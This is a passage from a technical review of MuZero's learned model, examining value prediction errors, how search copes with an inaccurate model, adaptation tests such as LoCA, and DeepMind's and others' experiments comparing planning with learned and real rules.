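The size of the errors is also hard to judge because the paper doesn't compare any of them with the error of a simple guess. CartPole is the easiest case, because an agent that keeps the pole up earns a discounted total of 9.87 in ten steps and 46.5 in 50. The errors are only about 2.5% and 8% of those totals, but a model that ignored the state and always predicted a reward of 1 would be almost exactly right about a policy that hardly ever drops the pole. In Breakout, the lowest-scoring bricks are worth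 one point each, so an error of 0.29 over five steps is less than a third of the value of one.

Short horizons can also exaggerate an error in timing. If the ball breaks a brick on step 5 but the model predicts the point on step 6, the five-step error is 0.99 with a discount of 0.997, although the point's long-run value is wrong by only 0.003. If most of the Breakout error were of this kind, the 50-step error would be about the same as the five-step error. It was nearly ten times larger, so the models must also have mispredicted whether points would be scored, or mistimed them by many steps.

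### Unlikely action sequences

A search has to evaluate actions the agent rarely takes. To test the model on such actions, He and colleagues took all 256 possible action sequences in each environment, using sequences of eight actions in CartPole and four in LunarLander and Breakout. For each sampled state, they ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to take them, then averaged the errors at each rank across states.

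Less likely sequences tended to have larger errors in all three environments and at every stage of training that He and colleagues plotted. The errors lay very roughly between 4 and 8 points in LunarLander and between 0.1 and 0.3 in Breakout. The trend seemed to strengthen as training went on, and He and colleagues suggested this might be because the agent's behaviour becomes more predictable. In CartPole, the probability of the most likely sequence rose from a few per cent after 500 training steps to well over half after 100,000, by which point the other 255 sequences supplied very little training data.

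Rarity may not be the only cause. The sequences a good agent avoids are also the ones with abrupt events, such as the pole falling or the lander crashing. The exact step of a crash may be hard to predict however many crashes the model has trained on. Retraining the models on a mixture of the agent's own games and random play would help separate the two explanations, because it would make crashes common in the data without changing how inherently hard they are to predict.

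For planning, the direction of the error matters as well as its size. If a model predicts −60 for a crash whose true value is −100, the error is 40, but the search will still avoid the crash. An error of 5 in favour of a slightly worse move can change the agent's choice. The test uses absolute errors, so it shows where the model is inaccurate but not how often the inaccuracy would make a planner choose a worse move.

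### Models and policies from different stages of training

No sensible agent would follow most of the 256 sequences, so the next test used policies that matter more for learning. He et al. saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to predict the value of the same agent's behaviour policy from another. If an early model doesn't predict a high value for a later, better policy, searching deeper inside that model won't help the agent find it.

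These are the CartPole errors over ten steps, from He's dissertation. Each row is a model and each column a policy, labelled by training step.

| Model | Policy at 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.24 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 2,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| 8,000 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 32,000 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
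| 100,000 | 1.22 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Errors can be compared only within a row, because each row uses states from a different stage of the agent's play. The model is most accurate for the policy from its own stage in every row here except the fourth, where another policy's error is 0.01 lower. For LunarLander and Breakout, this pattern has no exceptions. The final CartPole model has an error of 1.22 for the earliest policy, nearly five times its error for its own policy, so models can lose accuracy on behaviour that is no longer in the training data.

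Over 50 steps, this pattern mostly disappears. A model is most accurate for its own policy in only five of the 15 rows, three of them in LunarLander. In CartPole and Breakout, all five models in each have their lowest error for the earliest and worst policy, probably because bad policies earn little reward. Once the pole has fallen, there is no more reward to predict, and an agent that seldom hits a brick scores few points for the model to mispredict. The errors thus depend on how much reward a policy collects as well as on how familiar it is, so the long-horizon figures are weak evidence about familiarity.

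The early CartPole model still shows the problem that concerned He and colleagues. Over 50 steps, its error for the final policy was 22.66, nearly half of the 46.5 that a policy earns by keeping the pole up throughout. A search using that model would badly misjudge excellent play, rating it too low, too high, or a mix of the two.

But MuZero keeps training its model on new games, so it moves from its first policy to its last in stages. A model's error is only modestly higher for the next stage's policy than for its own. In CartPole, it rises from 1.24 to 1.50 for the first model and from 0.89 to 0.92 for the third. In LunarLander, the increase ranges from 9% to 28%. These results suggest a limit on how far an agent can improve before it needs new experience, not on how well it can eventually play.

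### Planning with the learned model and with the real rules

To see how the errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran four versions of the tree search. Each used either the learned model or the real rules, and either the agent's policy prior or a uniform prior that gives every action the same probability. They call search with the uniform prior "free search". This prior gives the search no information about which actions are good.

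They also made one large change to MuZero's search. At each new node, the program played random actions inside the model and added up the predicted rewards, instead of using the value network's estimate. Any benefit therefore has to come from the model or the prior. To save time, they limited planning to 16 steps ahead in CartPole, 128 in LunarLander and 32 in Breakout. The plots cover searches of up to about 50 simulations per move.

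| Search with the learned model | CartPole | LunarLander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | Works to some degree after some training, but far worse than with the real rules | Fails completely | Fails completely |
| Policy prior | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations | Improves with more simulations, but doesn't beat the prior alone |

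In CartPole and LunarLander, search improved on the policy prior by much more when it used the real rules instead of the learned model. He et al. took this as a clear sign that model error limits how much planning can improve the policy.

Comparison with the real rules is essential here, because unguided search can fail even with a perfect model. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which only one of *A* actions leads forward at each step and all the others lead to a dead end. If a planner tries *m* random sequences of *n* actions, the probability that at least one of them avoids the dead end is

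$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\Big)^m.$$

With ten actions, 1,000 random sequences have a 63% chance of including a particular three-step sequence, but only about a one in ten million chance of including a particular ten-step one. Unguided search, which uses a uniform prior, could have failed with MuZero's model just because there were too many sequences to search. But with the real rules, the disadvantage of unguided search shrank quickly as simulations increased, while with the learned model it showed no sign of shrinking, so the size of the search space can't explain the whole failure. The evidence from Breakout is less clear, because the gap between guided and unguided search was no larger with the learned model than with the real rules.

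The random rollouts make the test harsher than MuZero's normal search in two ways. They are longer than the training unroll, more than six times as long in Breakout and nearly 13 times in LunarLander. They also choose actions at random, which often produces sequences that the behaviour policy would hardly ever follow, and the model's errors were largest on such sequences. A good policy prior can't prevent this, because it guides the search only inside the tree, not during the rollout that follows.

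In an earlier test, He and colleagues compared complete MuZero agents, including the value network, with the same agents acting on their policy priors alone. Planning gave substantially higher scores in all three environments. The advantage disappeared in Breakout when rollouts replaced the value network. This is good evidence that the predicted rewards can't support planning over 32 steps, but it doesn't show that MuZero's normal search is useless in Breakout.

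### Whether the policy prior protects the search

Two of these results led He and colleagues to infer that the policy prior should steer the search away from the places where the model is wrong. The model is more accurate on likely actions, and training pulls the prior towards those same actions. The prior only saves time in AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules, but in MuZero it would also keep model errors out of the search.

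For example, in a hypothetical position with two moves, the model might correctly value move A at 0.6 but value move B at 0.7 when B is really worth 0.2. Suppose the policy prior gives A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.05. Under DeepMind's search rule, with unvisited moves counted as worth 0, the search doesn't try B until it has run roughly 130 simulations, so the error doesn't affect a search of 50. With a uniform prior, the search tries B on its fourth simulation and gives it about 32 of the 50 visits, so the agent favours the worse move.

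The protection has a price, because the guided search would miss B just as surely if it really were worth 0.7.

He's dissertation adds a direct check, which measured the value prediction error on the trajectories that the search simulated in CartPole after 2,000 training steps. The errors were lower with the policy prior than with the uniform one. This supports the inference, but the effect was moderate. All the errors in the plot lie between about 2.2 and 3.3, so the prior reduced them by at most a third. The visits also stayed closer to the policy prior's probabilities, but that is close to automatic under MuZero's search rule. The check covers only one environment, at an early stage of training.

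Even where the prior lowers the error, it may improve play mainly because it favors good moves, which help any search, rather than because it favors familiar ones. Giving a model the policy prior of a different agent that plays equally well but in another style could separate the two effects. If familiarity matters, the other agent's prior should help less than that of the model's own agent.

### The model as a richer representation

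If planning with the model adds so little, MuZero's success needs another explanation. He's dissertation suggests that the model may mainly give the agent a more powerful way to represent values and policies. A standard Q-learning network computes its values in one pass from the current observation. MuZero applies *g* repeatedly and combines the outputs of *f* at many nodes, so it does much more computation for each decision. The extra computation could improve the decision even if the unrolled states predicted the future poorly. The dissertation compares this with "model-free planning", in which researchers build a network with the structure of a planner but don't train it to model the environment. *Propositions accompanying the dissertation* states more broadly that MuZero's success "cannot be simply understood as AlphaZero plus a learned model".

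The dissertation presents this idea as speculation and does not test it. Some of its results are evidence against a strong version of the idea. In CartPole and LunarLander, search with the learned model beat the policy prior even with the value network removed and rollouts dependent on predicted rewards. Those predictions must have contained real information about the actions' effects.

The idea fits Breakout better, where planning helped only with the value network in place. But *f* computes values from unrolled states, and it can improve the choice of move only if it gives the right moves higher values. So even in Breakout, *g* must preserve some of the consequences of each move. The planning test there ruled out only that *g* predicts rewards well over a long rollout, and *g* could preserve some consequences without doing that.

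### Follow-ups since 2024

He et al. warned that their conclusions do not directly apply to methods that add other losses, such as EfficientZero. They suggested that consistency or reconstruction losses might help a model generalise when data is limited. Popovici later added both losses to MuZero but measured only game scores. It is still unknown whether either loss reduces the value prediction error on unfamiliar policies.

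He, Moerland and colleagues (2024) released their evaluation scripts as *Code associated with the publication*, so other researchers could repeat the tests on their own agents. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a replication or a direct reply. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* also found that the model becomes less accurate the further it unrolls, though it argues that search can make up for much of the error.

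Work by Chang and colleagues on related agents suggests that errors in the learned model may not explain every failure of planning. They compared TD-MPC2, which plans by search, with MR.Q, a similar agent that learns a model but normally acts without searching. The two agents predicted latent states and values over three steps with similar accuracy. Yet search improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all of a set of simulated control tasks and consistently made MR.Q worse. Chang and colleagues traced the harm to value functions that overestimate the value of the actions search selects, because they had been trained on actions chosen without search. Taking the lowest estimate from several value functions largely solved the problem.

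In MuZero this mismatch should be smaller, since the value network trains on games that the agent played with search. It may not disappear, because the tree still contains moves that the agent considers but never plays. He and colleagues replaced the value network with rollouts in their planning tests, which removed both this source of error and the network's benefits. Repeating their comparison of learned and real models with the value network restored would show how much of the loss in a normal MuZero search comes from the model.

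## How search copes with an inaccurate model

MuZero can choose a good move even when many of the values in its search tree are wrong. It compares moves by averaging their values over many nodes, so some errors cancel. An error that raises every move's value equally doesn't change which move ranks highest. The agent also starts each search from a new observation, so errors in one tree don't carry over to the next.

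*Demystifying MuZero Planning* examined these effects in the agents that Guei and colleagues had trained with decoders and concluded that planning corrects the model's errors. A 2020 test of adaptation gave less favourable results.

### Inside a Gomoku search tree

Guei and colleagues decoded ten nodes of a search tree from a Gomoku position in which Black was close to winning. The decoded boards were accurate for the five nodes that could occur in a real game and blurred for the five that could not.

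| Nodes | Policy prior | Value for Black |
|---|---|---|
| Root | none | 0.849 |
| Four possible positions | 0.114 to 0.972 | 0.953 to 0.992 |
| A stone on an occupied point | 0.0005 | 0.913 |
| Four positions after Black has won | 0.005 to 0.010 | 0.992 to 0.995 |

The illegal move has an unremarkable value, so only its tiny prior keeps the search from exploring it. After the game ends, the priors are close to 1/225 (0.0044), as they would be if spread evenly over the board. In one of these nodes, White also completes five in a row, but Black has already won, and the value correctly stays at 0.995 for Black.

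The share of search-tree nodes past the end of the game rose as the game neared its end and as the number of simulations increased from 16 to 1,600. To test whether the values of these nodes were reliable, Guei and colleagues took 500 games from late in training, unrolled the model from the first move to 100 steps past the last, and compared its values with the real result. The values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end and then deteriorated.

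That is about twice as far as MuZero is trained to unroll past the end of a game, which is at most five steps. It is also a clear case of a model getting the value right without representing the board, since a latent state only has to preserve who won once the game is over. The test doesn't cover nodes like the stone on an occupied point, which have no correct value to compare with.

### Values averaged over 1, 15 and 30 steps

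The search uses means, so Guei and colleagues also measured the error of a mean. With the upper index again counting unrolled steps, they compared

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}v_{t+n-1}^{0}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}v_{t-1}^{n}.$$

The left side averages the values of *N* consecutive encoded states, and the right side averages the values of unrolled states for the same moments. The values *N* = 1, 15 and 30 were chosen to match the average depth of search trees of different sizes. These depths correspond to 1, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations in Go and Gomoku, and to 1, 50 and more than 400 in Pong.

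| Game | Squared error with *N* = 1 | Effect of a larger *N* |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Grows during the game | Much lower error |
| Gomoku | Levels off at about 0.2 | Much lower error, nearly the same for 15 and 30 |
| Pong | Levels off | No significant change |

Guei and colleagues inferred that the Go and Gomoku values fluctuate around the right level, while the Pong values are consistently too high or too low by a limited amount. The first version of the paper, *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning* (Guei, 2024), reported this test only for Gomoku, and the revision added Pong.

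Guei and colleagues attributed the growing error at *N* = 1 in Go to longer unrolling, but the printed formula applies *g* only once when *N* = 1, at any point in the game. If they used the formula as printed, the growth must have another cause, such as values that are harder to predict late in the game.

The test is also easier than a real search in two ways. Like the earlier measurements of value error, it only compares two outputs of *f*, which could both be wrong. And it follows the moves actually played, whereas a search tree also contains unlikely moves, on which He and colleagues found larger errors.

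### Random errors and constant bias

Averaging reduces independent errors but not a constant bias. Suppose that move A is worth 0.60 and move B 0.50, and that every value below them in the tree is off by 0.30, upwards or downwards with equal probability and independently of the others. The mean of *n* values then has a typical error of $0.30/\sqrt n$, which shrinks as *n* grows. If the model also adds a constant 0.20 to every value below B, the mean for B approaches 0.70, so B looks better than A however many values are averaged.

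| Values averaged | Random error alone | Bias alone | Typical error for B with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.361 |
| 15 | 0.077 | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| 30 | 0.055 | 0.200 | 0.207 |
| 400 | 0.015 | 0.200 | 0.201 |

400 values are enough to rank the moves correctly almost every time without the bias, but with it B's mean converges to 0.70, and more simulations make the search more likely to choose the worse move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, emphasizes that planning amplifies model errors because the search may keep choosing branches whose values the model overestimates.

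If the model added 0.20 to its estimates for both moves, A would still have the higher estimate. This could explain why the agent played Pong almost perfectly even though averaging didn't reduce the error.

Errors in a real tree probably lie between the random and constant cases. All the nodes below a move descend from the same latent state, so a mistake in that state can push many of their values in the same direction. If every pair of errors in the example had a correlation of 0.25, the typical error of the mean would never fall below 0.15, however many nodes the search added.

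### The argument from convergence

The 2025 revision also adds a theoretical argument. It starts from UCT, an older form of tree search, which picks the move *i* with the highest

$$\bar X_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar X_i$ is the mean result of the move so far, $n_i$ its number of visits and *n* the total number of visits. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that the probability of choosing a wrong move tends to zero as the simulations increase. Guei and colleagues adapted this to MuZero as follows.

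1. Each result is now a value from the network, equal to the true value $\mu_i$ plus an error $\delta$.
2. The mean is therefore $\mu_i+\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the mean of the errors.
3. They assume that individual errors tend to grow with the depth of the unroll, as their error curves indicated.
4. They also assume that the mean error tends to shrink as more values enter it, as the averaging test indicated.
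5. If $\Delta_i$ tends to zero, the search still converges on the best move.

But a mean error can shrink without tending to zero, as it does in the table above. Assuming that it shrinks nearly assumes the conclusion, and the Pong result contradicts that assumption. The argument establishes only that random errors with a mean of zero don't invalidate the guarantee.

*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction in a proof for a related search, splitting the error at the deepest nodes into a sampling error and the bias of the value function. The sampling error allowed after *n* visits is $n^{-1/3}$, which is 0.1 after 1,000 visits and 0.01 after a million. The bias is a separate term, and limiting it requires an assumption about the value function.

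The guarantee also applies only in the limit of infinite search. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) points out that, in the worst case, the time UCT takes to converge can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. The guarantee therefore gives little assurance about a search of 16 or 400 simulations.

### Playing strength and the number of simulations

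Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations per move in all five games and expressed each agent's performance as a percentage of its performance at 400 simulations.

- In Go and Gomoku, more simulations made the agents stronger.
- In Pong, the number made no difference, because the agent already had the best possible score.
- In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the number reached the thousands.

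They suggested that accumulated value errors eventually harm the search in the last two games. These agents trained with only 18 simulations per move, so a search of 2,000 is more than 100 times larger than any they used in training. The decline does not mean that search is harmful at ordinary sizes.

The study didn't test the same agents searching with the real rules, so it can't show how much stronger the Go agent would be with a perfect model, or whether the learned model caused the decline in the Atari games. More search can lead to worse decisions even with exact rules, an effect known as lookahead pathology.

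Nguyen and Ramanujan demonstrated the effect in artificial two-player games in which every position is a win or a loss. In the harshest version, each player has only one correct move in any winning position. For such a game with two moves per position, the table shows the share of positions that are won for the searching player, both below a winning move and below a losing one.

| Moves from the root | Below the winning move | Below the losing move |
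|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

Eight moves down, a plain average over the positions hardly distinguishes the two moves, even though every evaluation is correct. A good search avoids this by concentrating its visits on the best replies. Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem covers searches that spread their visits almost evenly, because it requires an exploration constant of at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\ln N)}$ for a search of *N* nodes, or about 8,500 for 1,000 nodes. They also found the effect in experiments under a wider range of conditions. Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man are not two-player games, so this is only a possible explanation for their decline, but excluding it would require a run with the real game.

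### Adapting to a change in one region

In all of these tests, the agents played the game they had trained on. A model should be most useful when something changes, because the agent can use it to work out the consequences without experiencing them. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of this ability called local change adaptation (LoCA), which has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends of the environment.

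1. The agent trains until its learning has converged. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, so from most places it should go to T1.
2. The reward for T1 drops to 1. The agent now trains only in a small area around T1 that it can't leave, so it sees the new reward but nothing else.
3. The agent trains in the whole environment with the new rewards. At intervals, the researchers start it between the two goals and record the fraction *f* of episodes in which it reaches T2.

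The LoCA regret adds up the shortfalls:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_i(1-f_i)\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. If an agent reaches T2 in none of its episodes, then in half of them, then always, with 1,000 steps between evaluations, its regret is 1,500. An ideal model-based agent has a regret of zero, because it can work out from the second phase alone that T2 is now the better goal.

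Van Seijen and colleagues used a version of Mountain Car with T1 at the top of the hill and T2 at rest in the valley. They took their MuZero from muzero-pytorch, an open reimplementation by Anurag Koul, and gave it a latent state of eight numbers and 50 simulations per move. They compared it with Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that learns action values directly from experience. They varied the length of the training unroll and the amount of random noise MuZero adds to the policy prior at the root. The table gives regret in thousands of steps, with standard errors.

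| Agent | Three-step unroll | Five-step unroll |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, noise 0.1 | 5.93 ± 0.58 | 6.12 ± 0.85 |
| MuZero, noise 0.2 | 2.24 ± 0.41 | 2.46 ± 0.38 |
| MuZero, noise 0.4 | 4.35 ± 0.19 | 4.66 ± 0.31 |

Sarsa(λ) scored 7.30 ± 1.05. The best MuZero agents clearly beat it, but their scores were still well above zero. With a noise of 0.1, MuZero's advantage over Sarsa(λ) could have been due to chance, and with 0.6 or more, MuZero no longer learned the right policy. Doubling the simulations to 100 made no substantial difference.

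Van Seijen and colleagues suspected that parts of MuZero depend on its past behaviour. In a small grid world, they compared simple models that predict one, two or five steps ahead. Regret was 1,680 steps for the one-step model, 24,870 for the two-step model and 34,770 for the five-step model. A prediction over several steps depends on the agent's actions in between, so the two- and five-step models kept predicting the results of the old policy. MuZero's *g* advances one action at a time, but its value network learns from past behaviour.

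The value network probably contributes a great deal to the poor result. The drive to either goal takes roughly 80 to 120 steps, and a tree built by 50 simulations can't be more than 50 moves deep. Even with perfect dynamics, a search from the middle of the valley would often have to rely on values learned under the old rewards. The result is therefore a failure of the whole agent, and *g* may not be its main cause.

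### Criticism and revision of the test

Van Seijen and Chandar, who helped introduce the measure, later criticised it with Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues. Their 2022 paper, *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, points out that the measure depends on arbitrary choices, such as where the evaluation starts and how long the agent has to reach T2. In an environment with random outcomes, even an ideal agent may sometimes end up at the wrong goal.

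Their main objection is that by the third phase the agent can visit the whole environment, so almost any learning method will adapt, with or without a model. Better exploration or features can also speed up adaptation. A regret of zero still shows that an agent has adapted, but the difference between regrets of 2,240 and 7,300 is weak evidence of how model-based the two agents are. The criticism therefore applies less to MuZero's failure to reach zero than to its lead over Sarsa(λ).

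The revised test is pass or fail. An agent passes if it earns close to the best possible return in both phases. In the second phase, it trains only around T1, but the researchers evaluate it more widely. Wan and colleagues found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents whose models learn to reconstruct images, both failed the test.

They did not retest MuZero but offered an explanation for its result. MuZero's value targets include search values stored when the agent played, and in the second phase it plays only around T1, so the targets for the rest of the environment stay as they were. Van Seijen and colleagues' agent also had a target network, modelled on DeepMind's variant with reanalysis, so its targets may have been less out of date than this explanation implies.

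Later work shows that the training data can be the obstacle. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changed which stored experience an agent discards. When a new sample arrives, the agent drops the oldest samples close to it, rather than the oldest overall. This removes the outdated rewards around T1 but keeps the experience from elsewhere. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler agent all passed the revised test.

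Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added harder versions of the test, with random rewards and with an area around T1 that becomes slippery. They also used PlaNet, Dreamer and a simpler agent rather than MuZero, so the evidence on how MuZero handles this kind of test still comes from the 2020 experiment.

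### Where the results agree and conflict

Guei et al. wrote that MuZero corrects its errors by planning. He et al. concluded that model error limits how much planning can improve a policy. These statements are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Guei et al. compared each agent with itself at 400 simulations, while He et al. compared the learned model with the real rules. Suppose an agent wins 50% of its games without search, 65% when it searches with its model and 80% when it searches with the real rules. Search with the model helps despite the errors, but gives only half the improvement that search with the real rules would.

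Both studies also found Breakout difficult. Search helped He and colleagues' agents there only with the value network, and Guei and colleagues' agent performed worse with very large searches. The two groups' agents came from different codebases, and only one group used a consistency loss, so the difficulty is unlikely to be specific to one implementation.

The findings conflict more on how additional search affects the errors. Averaging reduced them in Go and Gomoku, but in He and colleagues' tests without a policy prior, more simulations didn't close the gap between the learned model and the real rules. The choice of moves may explain the difference. The averaging test followed moves the agents had played, where errors may be small and fairly random. A search without a prior tries many unfamiliar moves, where a model with little data could be repeatedly wrong in the same direction. The LoCA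 result fits this explanation, since that test requires a policy the agent hasn't been following, but the stale value targets could also explain it.

Researchers could answer part of the question with Guei and colleagues' agents. MiniZero also trains AlphaZero agents, so it already contains the rules of Go and Gomoku. Researchers could run the same search but use the real rules to generate each node's board and *h* to encode it, then compare this version with the original at 16, 400 and 10,000 simulations. They could do the same in Breakout with the Atari emulator. If the agent still got worse at thousands of simulations without *g*, the cause would have to be the search or the value network.

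## What DeepMind measured on its own agents

In 2020, DeepMind's researchers ran their own comparison of the learned model with the real simulator, keeping the value network in place. A year earlier, the original MuZero paper had measured how much the agents gain from longer searches. Both results are game scores, as is nearly all of DeepMind's evidence. One study also decoded MuZero's latent states, and another compared the values that a related agent computed from encoded and unrolled states. Each study trained its own agents, so a result from one study may not hold for the agents in another.

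### Longer searches in Go

The best evidence that a MuZero model can support deep planning comes from the full-size Go agent in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*. In training, this agent ran 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. Schrittwieser and colleagues then let the trained agent search for up to 10 seconds per move and did the same with AlphaZero, which searches using the real rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero even at 10 seconds, which is 100 times its search time in training and enough for about 80,000 simulations if the speed stays constant.

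DeepMind had trained the model to unroll only five steps. The paper plots search depth, with a line marking those five steps, but its text doesn't discuss the depths. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, searches with 400 simulations on a smaller board already had an average depth of about 15, so DeepMind's longest searches almost certainly relied on states far beyond the trained five steps.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned model, however, because AlphaZero and MuZero are separately trained agents with different policy and value networks. At 800 simulations MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero, although it did less computation per node. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that each application of *g* might build on computation already stored in the tree and so improve the evaluation of the position. If so, better evaluations could have offset some of the harm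 from model errors. Running MuZero's own networks with the real rules of Go would isolate the model's effect better, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

### The plateau in Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the number of simulations per move for their Atari agents, which had trained with 50. The mean score over all 57 games rose until about 100 simulations, then stayed level and fell slightly in much longer searches. The agents still scored well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing from the policy prior.

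The paper says this contrast with Go is "presumably" due to a less accurate model in Atari. That fits the finding in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* that latent states decode better in board games, but the experiment itself doesn't test it. Several other things could flatten the curve:

- The policy prior may already have absorbed most of the benefit of search, as Schrittwieser and colleagues themselves suggested.
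- Some games leave no room for improvement. With 50 simulations, the agents already had the highest possible scores in Pong and Boxing.
- In other games the agents had learned almost nothing. They scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and 0.4 in Venture, and a longer search can't do much with networks that have hardly ever seen a reward.
- A few games dominate the mean. Seven of the 57 supply about half of it at 50 simulations, so a flat average could hide gains in some games and losses in others.

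Schrittwieser and colleagues ran two further experiments on Ms. Pac-Man to study search during training. In one, they replaced MuZero's objective with Q-learning, a standard method without search, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. In the other, they trained agents with different numbers of simulations per move and tested them all with 50. An agent trained with only six simulations still learned an effective policy, even though six simulations can't try each of the game's eight actions once. Searches this small need very little from the model beyond the first step or two. Training with more simulations gave much better results.

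### From scores to model errors

A score depends on the model only through the moves the agent chooses. Suppose that move A is better than move B, with true values $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and that the search gets them wrong by $e_A$ and $e_B$. If the agent picks the move with the higher estimate, it still picks A as long as

$$e_B-e_A<Q_A-Q_B.$$

Suppose moves A and B have true values of 0.60 and 0.50. An agent that overestimates A by 0.30 and B by 0.35 still chooses A, but overestimating B alone by 0.12 makes it choose the worse move. Playing strength is therefore evidence about how errors differ between moves, in the positions the agent reaches and for the moves its search considers. Strong play doesn't rule out large errors that all moves share, errors in branches the search never visits, or errors in features that don't affect value.

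A low score doesn't show that the model is bad either, because the policy prior, the value network or the search itself could be the cause.

The shape of the Go curve is more informative than its height. Longer searches average away random errors but not a constant bias, so if the model had often been biased towards bad moves, MuZero should have fallen behind AlphaZero as the searches grew longer. It kept up across a hundredfold increase in search length, so large biases of that kind were probably rare in the lines it searched. This constrains DeepMind's Go model, but only narrowly, because the latent states 20 moves deep could still have stopped representing stones that no longer mattered, or lain in a different region from the encoded states.

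### Search for learning, for data and for acting

MuZero searches for three purposes: to compute training targets, to choose the moves that become training data, and to choose moves in the final test. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these uses. They retuned MuZero for eight tasks:

- the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero;
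- Minipacman, a small maze game whose ghosts move partly at random;
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, in which a wrong push can make the level impossible;
- Go on a 9×9 board;
- three simulated bodies to control, called Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid.

These weren't the agents of the 2019 paper. The Ms. Pac-Man agent scored about 45,000, for instance, while the 2019 agent scored about 243,000.

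In the tables below, 0 is the score of an untrained agent and 100 is the score of full MuZero. "One step" means the search looked only one move ahead.

| Variant | Search for targets | Search for training moves | Search in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step | No | No | 46.7 |
| Learn | Full | No | No | 68.5 |
| Data | One step | Full | No | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Full | Full | No | 90.3 |
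| Full MuZero | Full | Full | Full | 100 |

The medians hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |

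In six of the eight tasks, agents that had searched throughout training kept at least 87% of their strength when tested without search. High scores in those tasks are weak evidence that the model predicts well during play, because the policy prior could earn most of the points alone. Acrobot and Go were the exceptions. The Go agent's win rate against Pachi, a Go program of strong amateur level, fell from 72% to 40% without search, so its model must have been supplying useful information during play.

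Even in training, the search rarely had to be deep. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree's depth to one, two, three or five steps, or left it unlimited, and then measured how well the policy prior performed without search. The limit made little difference in most tasks, and two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man, but made the agent worse in Minipacman. A model that was accurate for only two steps could therefore have produced much of these policies' strength. The number of simulations had a stronger effect than the depth, though too many simulations in training also hurt performance in many tasks.

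### The learned model and the simulator

Unlike He and colleagues, Hamrick and colleagues kept the value network when they compared learned and real models. They let the finished agents for every task except Go search with up to 625 simulations per move, using either the learned model or the real simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the score. The correlation is 1 if more search always goes with a higher score and −1 if it always goes with a lower one.

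| Task | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Cheetah | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Hero | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | −0.23 | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |
| Sokoban | 0.72 | 0.95 |

With the learned model, only the correlations for Acrobot, Sokoban and Minipacman are statistically distinguishable from zero. With the simulator, all are except Hero's.

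Despite the high correlation, most of these agents had little to gain from a perfect model. With the learned model, normal search raised scores by a median of 7.4 percentage points over no search, but at 625 simulations the agents scored 4.7 points below their normal level. With the simulator, searches of 25, 125 and 625 simulations raised scores above the normal level by a median of only about 2 points.

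Ms. Pac-Man was the big exception. Its score at 625 simulations more than doubled when the agent used the simulator. For this one Atari game, the result supports DeepMind's guess that model errors limit the benefit of longer searches. It probably overstates the effect, because the simulator also reveals information the agent can't observe. The agent saw only the last four frames, which don't show when the ghosts will stop being edible, but searching in the simulator can reveal this. In Hero, more search didn't help even with the simulator, so something other than the model must have limited the agent.

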